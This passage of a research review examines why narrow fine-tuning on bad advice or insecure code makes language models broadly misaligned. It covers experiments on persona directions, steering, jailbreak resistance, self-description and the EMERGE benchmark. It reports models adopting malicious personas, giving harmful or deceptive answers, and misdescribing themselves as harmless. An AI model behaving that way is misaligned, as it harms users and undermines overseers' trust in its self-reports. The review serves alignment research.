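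The main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bard and leviathan, to sober professional ones, such as evaluator and reviewer. Roles lined up along it very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles.

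Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. When told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the question. Steering toward the Assistant made persona-based jailbreaks less effective. A gentler method, which raises the activity along the axis only when it falls below the Assistant's typical level, also made them less effective, and it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities.

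The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the Assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the axes extracted before and after post-training looked very similar. For Gemma, however, the researchers computed the base model's map of characters from answers that the post-trained model had written, which probably made the two maps more alike. The base model can clearly represent these differences between speakers, but it might arrange characters somewhat differently when it writes its own text.

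Distance from the Assistant is a poor guide to which character has taken its place. Lu and colleagues found that roles farther from the Assistant were more likely to comply with harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far away, and the demon was more harmful. OpenAI similarly found that suppressing assistant-like features is often not enough to make a model malicious. Something else must also push it toward malice.

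### A direction that different datasets share

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction, again as a difference between averages, from each of several models that different kinds of bad advice had made misaligned. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8, and that a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another. If bad medical, financial and sports advice all move a model the same way, they may well be moving it toward something it had before any of this training.

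How similar the directions appear depends on how similarity is measured. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, point out that a model's activity varies far more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions look alike. To correct for this, they rescaled the activity to vary equally in every direction. In their Qwen2.5 models, the cosine between the directions for bad financial and bad sports advice then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and bad medical advice. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code still had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise does not explain the low values.

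Drake and Eberstadt conclude that each kind of bad data brings out a largely separate direction, though the directions have a small part in common. Li and colleagues likewise found little similarity between directions from advice and directions from code, so the phrase "the misalignment direction" is probably misleading.

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice may produce misalignment with the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They used three versions of a small Qwen model, each trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each of 368 heads, they copied the head's output from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activity toward misalignment. The same three heads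 were among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

They then restored the original outputs of each misaligned model's own top five heads. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five selected heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
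| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Top fives drawn at random from 368 heads would almost never have three in common. But the matching heads were all in the few layers just before the one where the researchers measured the effect, and some heads there may have a large influence after any kind of fine-tuning. The test also used only nine questions. Even so, restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the models, which suggests that a small part of the network accounts for much of the misalignment. This result doesn't show whether that part represents a character.

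### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

In a second paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Soligo and colleagues examined why training produces a broad change when the data requires only a narrow one. They compared a general solution, in which the model gives bad answers about everything, with a narrow one, in which it gives them only on the training topic. The general solution had a lower training error and was more stable.

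A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose that adding a shift s to a model's activity makes it give bad advice. The general solution adds s for every prompt x. The narrow solution adds

$$g(x)\,s,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a medical question}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the training data contains only medical questions, g(x) is always 1 and both solutions fit equally well. The narrow solution needs further weight changes to compute g, and these don't improve the fit. Training that favors small changes will therefore tend to leave g out, unless the data also includes good answers on other subjects, where computing g does improve the fit.

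The argument works with or without personas. With them, s is easy to learn because pretraining has already built a direction for people who give reckless or malicious advice, and the model uses it whatever the subject. Without them, s could be any change that helps produce the training answers, and it would spread because the model represents many prompts in overlapping ways. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such spread. Fine-tuning moved the representations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so where the two had overlapped beforehand. The representations of the test prompts before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores. Overlap explains which prompts a change will reach, but it is less clear whether it explains why training on wrong advice about cars should lead a model to recommend robbing a bank.

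If a model learns the general solution because it is simpler, a model with more trainable parameters should be better able to learn the narrow one. Drake and Eberstadt found this when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, first using adapters of different rank and then updating all of its weights. The last column shows the cosine between the resulting shift in the model's activations and the direction for misalignment.

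| Weights trained | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | About 0.3% | −0.10 |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt interpret this roughly as a sign that it had capacity only for a shift toward a character the model already had. But the pattern is far from general. Their models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment from insecure code at any adapter rank, and bad medical advice made the 32-billion model misaligned in about 22% of answers even when they trained all its weights. They suggest that such advice is already so close to general misalignment that extra capacity makes no difference.

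### Removing the direction during training

Steering can prove that a direction can control a behavior, but not that fine-tuning produced the behavior through that direction. A network may have several ways to reach the same answers, and steering may push its activity to levels it never reaches on its own. Changes that accompany misalignment are even weaker evidence. Rao and colleagues tracked sudden turns in the weights of adapters, which earlier work had reported as a sign of emergent misalignment, and found that they did not consistently coincide with bad behavior. A better test is to find the direction before fine-tuning, block it during training, and see whether the model still becomes misaligned.

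Nadaf measured how a description of the speaker changes activity inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote answers under a neutral prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in activity had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The sets from different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would. Around 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

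During fine-tuning on bad data, Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity at every step:

$$h\leftarrow h-UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the persona subspace, so the formula removes the part of h that lies in that subspace. The table shows the result alongside those of the other interventions in this study and in Drake and Eberstadt's, both from July 2026.

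| Study | Intervention | Misaligned answers, before and after | Random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf | Add the subspace to the original model | 0.0% → 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Nadaf | Remove the subspace after fine-tuning | Falls by about a third | Almost no change |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove the direction after fine-tuning | 21.4% → 9.8% | About 22% |
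| Drake and Eberstadt | Transplant the direction into another model | 0.6% → 2.8% | About 1.1% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Steer away from the direction during fine-tuning | 24.2% → 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |

The fall from 27.7% to zero is the most direct evidence so far that emergent misalignment depends on something already in the model. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to 0.00, although Nadaf had set the largest acceptable drop at 0.05. Perhaps a model that can't represent a reckless speaker can't learn to give reckless advice, so it had no narrow behavior to generalize. The experiment would then show that the subspace is necessary for the narrow behavior, but not why that behavior becomes broad.

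The random control is also rather weak, because a few random directions out of 5,120 contain very little of the model's activity, while directions that distinguish one speaker from another may contain much more. Nadaf acknowledges this but did not test equally active directions. The subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis (an average cosine of 0.565), so removing it might have reduced misalignment just by disrupting the Assistant. However, removing only the part that doesn't overlap still brought misalignment to zero.

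Nadaf also measured how the first weight update would move the model. Insecure code pushed it toward misaligned answers on other subjects about 7% more strongly than the same code paired with an educational request. The persona account predicts this difference, but it is small, and an update on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Most of the push in the first update evidently has nothing to do with the code author's intentions. After full training, the educational versions gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure ones (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

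### Transplanting and reversing it

A direction taken from a misaligned model might work only because of other changes that fine-tuning made to that model. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt applied the direction to a model that had the same pretraining but had not gone through the bad fine-tuning. That model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, or about 23 in every 800, compared with nine in 800 for random directions. The direction can therefore produce some misaligned answers without the rest of the fine-tuning, though far fewer than the fine-tuning itself produced in other models.

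When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment doubled in all three runs. Training seems to compensate for the steering, which makes the bad answers less probable, so the weights have to change further in the bad direction to fit them. Chen and colleagues had found that steering toward a bad trait during fine-tuning keeps the model from acquiring it, because the steering already supplies the trait and the weights don't have to change to produce it. Inoculation prompting may work for the same reason, with a prompt in place of the steering.

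This also helps explain why Nadaf's method had the opposite effect from steering away. The model can offset a fixed subtraction by adding the same amount back, but Nadaf's method deletes everything in the subspace at each step, so nothing the weights add there can affect the answer. Both results suggest that the training uses the direction. Otherwise, subtracting it should have had no more effect than subtracting a random one.

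Removing the direction after fine-tuning left about half of the misalignment in one study and two thirds in the other. Some of the behavior may have other causes, or removal may work less well once training has finished. Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of the finished weights. In the edited model, the same amount of steering as before was enough to bring back the bad behavior, and about 97% of the persona directions had formed again within the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

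These experiments provide less evidence about pretraining. Nadaf took the subspace from a post-trained model, so post-training could have created or sharpened it. Drake and Eberstadt found that their direction already distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones in the base model's activity, scoring about 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. But steering the base model along that direction mostly produced incoherent text. The base model seems to represent the difference but be unable to use it reliably in its output.

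The misalignment direction accounts for only a small part of what fine-tuning changes. In Drake and Eberstadt's adapters, the shift in activity had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.17 with that direction, which makes the direction's share of the shift about 1% to 3% (the cosine squared). By the same calculation, 56% to 64% of the shift in their post-trained models pointed back toward the base model. Part of that may come from training them on plain text without the usual chat markers. Training on secure code moved the models just as far toward the base model without making them malicious, so losing post-training can't by itself explain the malice.

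## Tests that set persona switching against other explanations

Measurements inside the network suggest that fine-tuning draws on something the model already had, but they don't establish that it is a character. Behavioral tests can also help decide between the explanations, which predict different results for which prompts bring out the worst answers, how well a misaligned model plays other people, and how it describes itself.

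### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that an evil persona explains it poorly. They fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then tried to predict which prompts would bring out evil answers, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each test prompt x, they recorded the original model's activity h(x) at the last token, in a middle layer. They compared it with the average activity μ on the training prompts:

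$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

The test prompts came from real users of a public chatbot site. Many such prompts give a model no opportunity to be evil, so the researchers ran 2,000 of them through a small model they had told to be evil and kept the 822 that got clearly evil answers.

After fine-tuning, evil answers became rarer as distance from the training data increased. The rank correlation between evilness and distance averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, where −1 would mean that evilness always falls as distance grows. The original models averaged only −0.07 on the same prompts, so the pattern comes from the training.

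Li and colleagues got the figure of −0.73 by sorting the prompts by distance, putting them in groups of up to 20, and correlating the group averages. Averaging removes much of the noise, so distance must predict individual answers less well. It also reduces the effect of random grading errors, which matters because the grader's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human scores, and about as well with those of two other language models. But averaging would not help if the grader were consistently harsher on some kinds of prompt.

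Two further checks had mixed results. The first found that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for evil answers, also lay closer to the advice datasets. This could explain part of the pattern for those datasets, but the pattern also held for insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not linked to closeness. The second used straight-line distance as the measure, which reversed the correlation for the Gemma model trained on insecure code. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the unusual size of that model's activations, which straight-line distance mostly reflects.

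*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* supports the general finding. Misalignment appeared more readily when training and test prompts had a similar underlying structure, and when the prompts left more room for coherent harmful answers.

Distance can predict where bad behavior will appear, but not what the behavior will be, because the formula uses only the prompts. If a developer kept the training prompts but replaced the bad answers with good ones, the distances would stay the same, yet the model should not start behaving badly. The similarity account therefore also has to explain what a model learns from a bad answer. The model could learn a character, or something simpler, such as a tendency to give reckless advice.

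### The same content as code

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while trying to keep its content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect blood donation, and the assistant wrongly answers that the user can't donate for at least six months. In the new version, the assistant writes code that deals with the same question. The researchers made a similar change to the dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, and turned the insecure code into advice.

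The code format produced less misalignment than the advice format on the usual eight questions, with an average difference of 52.5%. If the model had simply learned from training that the Assistant is malicious, the format should matter less than this. The similarity account predicts the difference because most test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. Vetter and colleagues likewise concluded that relevant content is not enough and that the structure or phrasing of the training answers is important.

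A defender of persona switching can reply that the two formats give different evidence about the speaker. A false rule in a program may be an honest bug, but the same falsehood is harder to excuse when told to a worried donor. The difference is even clearer with the rewritten insecure code, because in the advice version the assistant points out the flaw and dismisses the fix as "unnecessary fussiness", an attitude the code alone did not show.

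The models trained on code might also have tied their bad behavior to code, as GPT-4o did in the experiments with a Python cue. Answers to the standard questions can't show whether the effect is weaker or just hidden. Asking the same questions in code format would help. A large rise in misalignment would mean the recast data was nearly as harmful as the original.

### Removing another model's direction

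Soligo and colleagues first reported that several datasets share a direction for misalignment, but this direction also seems to depend on the data's format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical data rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

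The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time without intervention. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, and removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%.

This result would be strange if both datasets had moved the model toward one malicious character, because removing that character's direction should then have helped in both cases. One possible explanation is that the medical model was on the well-behaved side of the code direction. Removing a direction sets the model's position along it to zero, which would have pushed this model toward bad behavior. The removal might also have disrupted the model in a general way. Removing random directions would have tested this, but the comparison did not include that test.

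Another study, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reports that removing a direction derived from a different dataset did not remove the misalignment. Neither study supports the idea that a single direction accounts for all misalignment. This could still fit persona switching, because Marks and colleagues describe a range of hypotheses about the Assistant rather than one villainous persona, and training on insecure code could favor different hypotheses than training on medical advice.

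### Prompted villains and fine-tuned ones

If fine-tuning switches the Assistant to an evil persona, a fine-tuned model should resemble one prompted to be evil. Li and colleagues compared four models under three conditions: the model fine-tuned on insecure code, the original model with a system prompt telling it to be evil, and the original model with eight evil answers in its prompt. The table shows the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure code across all 2,000 user prompts.

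| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Eight evil examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona. The mixture of characters shows what this comparison can test. Let e_M(x) be how evil the malicious character M would be in answering prompt x. If the Assistant itself is harmless and M has the same weight w_M for every prompt, then

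$$\text{average evilness on }x\;\approx\;w_M\,e_M(x)$$

A uniform switch therefore predicts that the fine-tuned model will be most evil on the same prompts as the villain, not equally evil on every prompt, because even a villain gives fairly ordinary answers to some requests. This prediction fails badly for Gemma, where the fine-tuned model tends to be more evil on prompts where the villain is less evil. For Olmo, the correlations are almost identical. The average of −0.082 for the evil prompt hides this disagreement because it combines strongly negative and strongly positive results.

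The comparison also assumes that prompting and fine-tuning bring out the same evil persona. A model told to be evil may play a cartoon villain who is evil about everything, while insecure code suggests a sly character who hides the harm. The average evil score was 50 out of 100 with the prompt and 28 after fine-tuning, so the prompted character was at least more extreme.

The in-context results are harder to use because the examples in the prompt were answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, while distance was measured from the insecure code. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that has just read eight evil answers about boredom or money to be most evil on questions similar to programming tasks. A fairer test would put insecure code in the prompt or measure distance from the eight questions.

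*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a closer match to fine-tuning by putting narrow harmful examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples produced broad misalignment at rates from 1% to 24%, depending on the model and subject, and as few as two could have some effect. This supports persona switching, which predicts that examples should bring out similar traits in a prompt and in training. The paper instead attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, which would not require the model to infer anything about a character. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the effect, and telling them to follow the context increased it.

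### Whether a persona can depend on the prompt

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a uniform switch to one evil persona, at least in some models. They don't rule out a persona whose weight, w_M(x), changes with the prompt, as the experiments with cues already suggested. If this weight is highest for prompts that resemble the training data, evilness will fall as prompts become less like that data, even if the persona produces every evil answer.

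If predicting where a persona will appear requires measuring how similar a prompt is to the training data, the prediction depends mostly on similarity. The persona hypothesis is still needed to explain which traits appear together. A useful test would compare the rare evil answers to distant prompts with those to nearby ones. If a persona is responsible, the distant answers should be less frequent but have the same mixture of traits. If a weakened form of the training behavior is spreading instead, they should be milder or just poor advice.

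The effects of small wording changes are hard to explain under either account. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of Betley and colleagues' questions, in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The highest and lowest average evilness scores among the versions differed by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Chance may explain much of this difference. If three answers in ten scored 90 and the rest 0, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically differ by about 40 points even if the added tokens had no effect. But chance can't explain all of the variation, because a formula could predict part of it.

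The successful formula did not use distance, which had almost no predictive value for these changes. Li and colleagues instead fitted a direction v to the fine-tuned model's evil scores on the 822 user prompts, and used

$$\text{predicted evilness}=\big(h(x)-\mu\big)\cdot v$$

where h(x) and μ here come from averages over the tokens of the answers. On the altered questions, its predictions had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the model's evilness, and on paraphrases 0.33 to 0.42. This shows that the sensitivity to wording has some structure. But fitting v requires scores from the model after fine-tuning, so it can't forecast misalignment in advance as distance can. A stable character shouldn't care much about a stray token either, so the result is awkward for persona switching too, unless the token affects which character answers.

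Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on all their models. Reinforcement learning might give a different pattern, because it may depend more on characters the model can already play.

### Overlapping features and varied evidence

Another explanation starts from the way networks store concepts. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If training strengthens feature i by an amount a, a nearby feature j becomes stronger by roughly

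$$a\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where d_i and d_j are the directions of the two features. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, tested this idea in five models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families. Features linked to data that causes misalignment lay closer to features for harmful behavior than features from other data did. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features cut misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random examples, and filtering with a language model as judge was also less effective.

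This overlap would explain a broad change without any inference about the speaker, but it doesn't explain why bad health advice lies close to toxic speech. The reason may be that the same kinds of people produce both in the pretraining text, in which case the overlap might be how the network implements a persona. The same reply applies to the simplicity argument in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Soligo and colleagues (2026) could train a narrow solution only by adding a penalty for changing the model's other behavior, and they found that the general solution had more influence on predictions of pretraining text. We would expect that influence if the general solution is a character, but other common patterns in the text would have it too.

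Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects to try to separate inference from side effects. If a model treats the examples as evidence about their author, an author who gives bad advice on medicine, money, sports and code should look worse than one who gives bad advice on only one of them. If the broad change is only a by-product of learning each task, spreading the data should weaken it.

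Nadaf used about 230,000 tokens of bad data and measured how much the log-probability of misaligned answers rose on unrelated questions. Training on all four subjects together raised it by 128.2 units. Adding up the weight changes from four separate training runs raised it by 115.6, so learning the subjects together had an extra effect. However, training on a harmless mixture of four subjects raised it by 115.2, so nearly all of the rise had nothing to do with bad advice. When Nadaf also accounted for changes in the probability of well-behaved answers, training on the subjects together had less effect than combining the separate runs.

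The four-subject model's answers were graded as misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides only weak support for the persona account's prediction that varied evidence strengthens the effect.

Nadaf also tested a stronger prediction, that if the model can freely revise its representation of who is speaking, changes along the persona directions should barely reduce predictive accuracy. The error rose about seven times as steeply around its minimum along these directions as along random ones. A defender of the persona-switching explanation could reasonably say that the prediction was wrong from the start, since a model that relies on information about who is speaking should be very sensitive to changes in it.

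### Erosion of earlier training

Fine-tuning might undo what post-training added and expose the base model's behavior, rather than bring out a new character. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the post-trained model, and the post-trained model after further training on insecure code.

One comparison used a harmful answer that expresses a wish to kill people who are dangerous to the model. The post-trained model gave this text a low probability, while the base and misaligned models gave it similar, much higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the post-trained model favored continuations such as "help". The other two spread probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

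Giordani also defined an alignment direction, the post-trained model's average activity on insecure code minus the base model's. In early layers, the misaligned model was close to the post-trained model along this direction, but in later layers it moved toward the base model. Post-training had also shifted activity on insecure code and on toxic chat in partly the same direction. Damage to that shared direction could explain why training on code affects conversation.

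These measurements show that the misaligned model resembles the base model in some respects, but they could easily miss differences. A model's position along one line doesn't show whether it also moved in other directions. In the previous section's experiments, secure code moved models just as far back toward the base model without making them malicious. Bad advice also made OpenAI's helpful-only model malicious, even though that model had no safety training to lose.

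Part of Giordani's own evidence fits persona switching better than erosion. He compared the weight changes that training on insecure code would produce with those from the same code in an educational setting. Changes from the same dataset were similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. Persona switching explains why the reason for a request should matter, but erosion alone doesn't.

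The word "opposed" may overstate the difference, though. Giordani centered the changes before comparing them. If this meant subtracting the average over both datasets, it could have produced the opposition by itself. Suppose the two datasets produce changes g + a and g − a, where a is much smaller than g. The changes are almost identical, but subtracting their average, g, leaves only a and −a, which point in opposite directions. Nadaf's measurements suggest something like this may have happened. In a smaller Qwen model, the effects of the first update from the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across test prompts.

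Erosion and persona switching may also overlap. A base model can produce many characters, so weakening post-training would make the Assistant less likely to appear and the others more likely. But this would bring back a broad mixture of characters, most of them harmless, so it does not explain why the misaligned models so often give harmful advice in the manner of an assistant.

### Characters that lose their detail

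Persona switching requires that fine-tuning leave the stored characters intact. To test this, Costa and Vicente asked models to play characters unrelated to the training data, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants.

They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, each in its original form and after training on secure or insecure code. Each version played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. If μ_pq is character p's average rating on question q, and σ_pq is the spread of the ten repeated ratings, two numbers summarize the results:

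$$S=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[\operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq})\big],\qquad R=\frac{1}{\operatorname{mean}_{p,q}(\sigma_{pq})}$$

S measures how much the characters differ from each other, and R how consistently each character answers.

Training on insecure code made the characters' answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Consistency R fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, so repeated ratings varied about four times as much. But it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. Large reversals were more specific to insecure code. In GPT-4o, repeated ratings by the same character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

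GPT-4o showed similar changes on a personality questionnaire. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice also lowered consistency in two Qwen models by 38% to 47%, while good medical advice lowered it by 26%. S rose by 4% to 16%, much less than with insecure code, and several of those increases could be due to chance.

Lost ability doesn't seem to be the cause. None of the four main models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a general knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 of 300 simple lookup questions correctly in the same format.

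These results contradict a version of persona switching in which only the Assistant changes. It is less clear that they show the "collapse" Costa and Vicente describe. If the model were confusing its characters with each other, their average ratings should become more alike. But S, which measures how much those ratings differ, rose by an average of 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Moving all the characters' answers toward the ends of the scale increases the differences between them, so the characters may have become cruder without becoming less distinct.

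Costa and Vicente also measured the internal activity of one Qwen model as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They calculated how many directions effectively carried the differences between characters:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Each λ_i is the amount of variation along one direction, so PR is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. Moving all the characters by the same amount doesn't change PR. In the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original, and about 7 percentage points of that drop were beyond the effect of secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a point. The damage in this model is therefore real but small, and it is greatest just before the network produces its output.

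Fine-tuning could also distort the whole space of characters without shrinking it. Preliminary measurements on a few open models suggest that narrow fine-tuning moves nearly all the characters in a common direction, and that the Assistant moves farther than most in the more misaligned models. The common movement also appeared in a control that stayed well behaved, so it can't by itself explain the malice. In these models, the characters spread over more dimensions after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Costa and Vicente found. The Assistant's extra movement fits persona switching, but the common movement shows that the other characters change too.

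A more direct test compares the Assistant's answers after fine-tuning with those of toxic characters played by the original models. The toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to almost everything, including care and fairness. If they had switched to a toxic character, they should have rated those two low. A defender of persona switching can say that a malicious assistant would pretend to have good values, but that could explain almost any answer on a questionnaire.

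Costa and Vicente propose separating damage from switching by repeating the bad training with an added objective that keeps the role-played characters' answers unchanged. If the Assistant still became malicious, switching would not require damage. If it stayed well behaved, damage would be much more likely to be part of the cause.

### Models that misdescribe themselves

A model with a consistent malicious character should also identify itself as malicious, unless it has a reason to lie. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data. They gave each model 150 pairs of descriptions, each pair describing a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked 350 questions on sensitive subjects ten times each and counted how many questions got at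 least one harmful answer.

| Training data | Worst of ten answers is harmful | Identifies with the harmful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to identify their own answer when it was paired with an invented alternative. The model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code did so 97% of the time when its answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between datasets, but it was smaller.

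Persona switching explains the first group well, because a malicious character would naturally say that it is malicious. It has more trouble explaining the other models, especially those trained on legal and security advice, which are among the most harmful. These models may be lying, and the insecure code data does show an assistant that conceals harm. But the assistant in the medical data also presents its bad advice as sincere, and the model trained on that data describes itself openly.

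Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens traits that cause harm without much affecting the traits behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated in every model. This finding can fit with persona switching, since Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant may not be one coherent character. But a collection of traits that can change independently is a weaker idea than a persona, and it gives less reason to expect training on bad code to produce malice.

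The datasets' style or construction might explain the split better than their subject does. All three datasets that produced consistent models came from Turner and colleagues, and the other three came from elsewhere. Turner's datasets also lay close together in Li and colleagues' measurements. Fine-tuning models on new legal data written in the style of Turner's medical data would test whether style or subject matters more.

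In the same study, models that had been through the bad training became less harmful after further training on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. Training on 600 examples in which it denies being conscious also reduced harm. Neither set teaches the model to give good advice, but both show an AI system reflecting on what it is, which Weckauff and colleagues suggest may have strengthened the normal Assistant. Examples about self-awareness did not have the same effect, so the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the result.

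### Eight behaviors instead of one rate

A single misalignment rate can make different changes look like the same one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures eight behaviors separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. Its 3,202 test items exclude, for each model, any that belong to the subject of its training data. If a behavior occurs at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, its score is

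$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* applies this to eight open models and 13 datasets, for a total of 104 fine-tuned models. Twelve of the datasets have a control with the same prompts but good answers. The controls scored near zero, which is strong evidence that the content of the answers matters. Neither distance between prompts nor erosion from fine-tuning in general would explain this difference, although both accounts can be extended to include the content.

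Models with the same overall misalignment often behave differently, which would be unexpected if every dataset brought out the same character, just to different degrees. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a score of 0.18 for discrimination.

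The rate on the eight questions still accounted for about 60% of the variation in the separate behaviors. This fits either a general shift toward bad behavior, with further changes that depend on the data, or several overlapping characters. To support the persona account specifically, its defenders would need to predict each dataset's profile from the kind of person who would write that dataset, before seeing the results.

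Susceptibility also varied, from an average score of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect errors rather than malice. Qwen3.8-27B's result is hard to explain under any of the accounts, because its training appeared to work normally but almost nothing spread beyond the training data. Its unusual architecture may be the reason, since the adapters changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the exact ranking could change with more runs.

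Some of the apparent misalignment might disappear with better grading. The forum post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes training a small Qwen model on several harmless datasets. The usual grading method found emergent misalignment in the model, but reading the answers by hand suggested that the method overestimates the effect. EMERGE's matched controls guard against such overestimates better than a fixed threshold does, but EMERGE still uses language models as graders.

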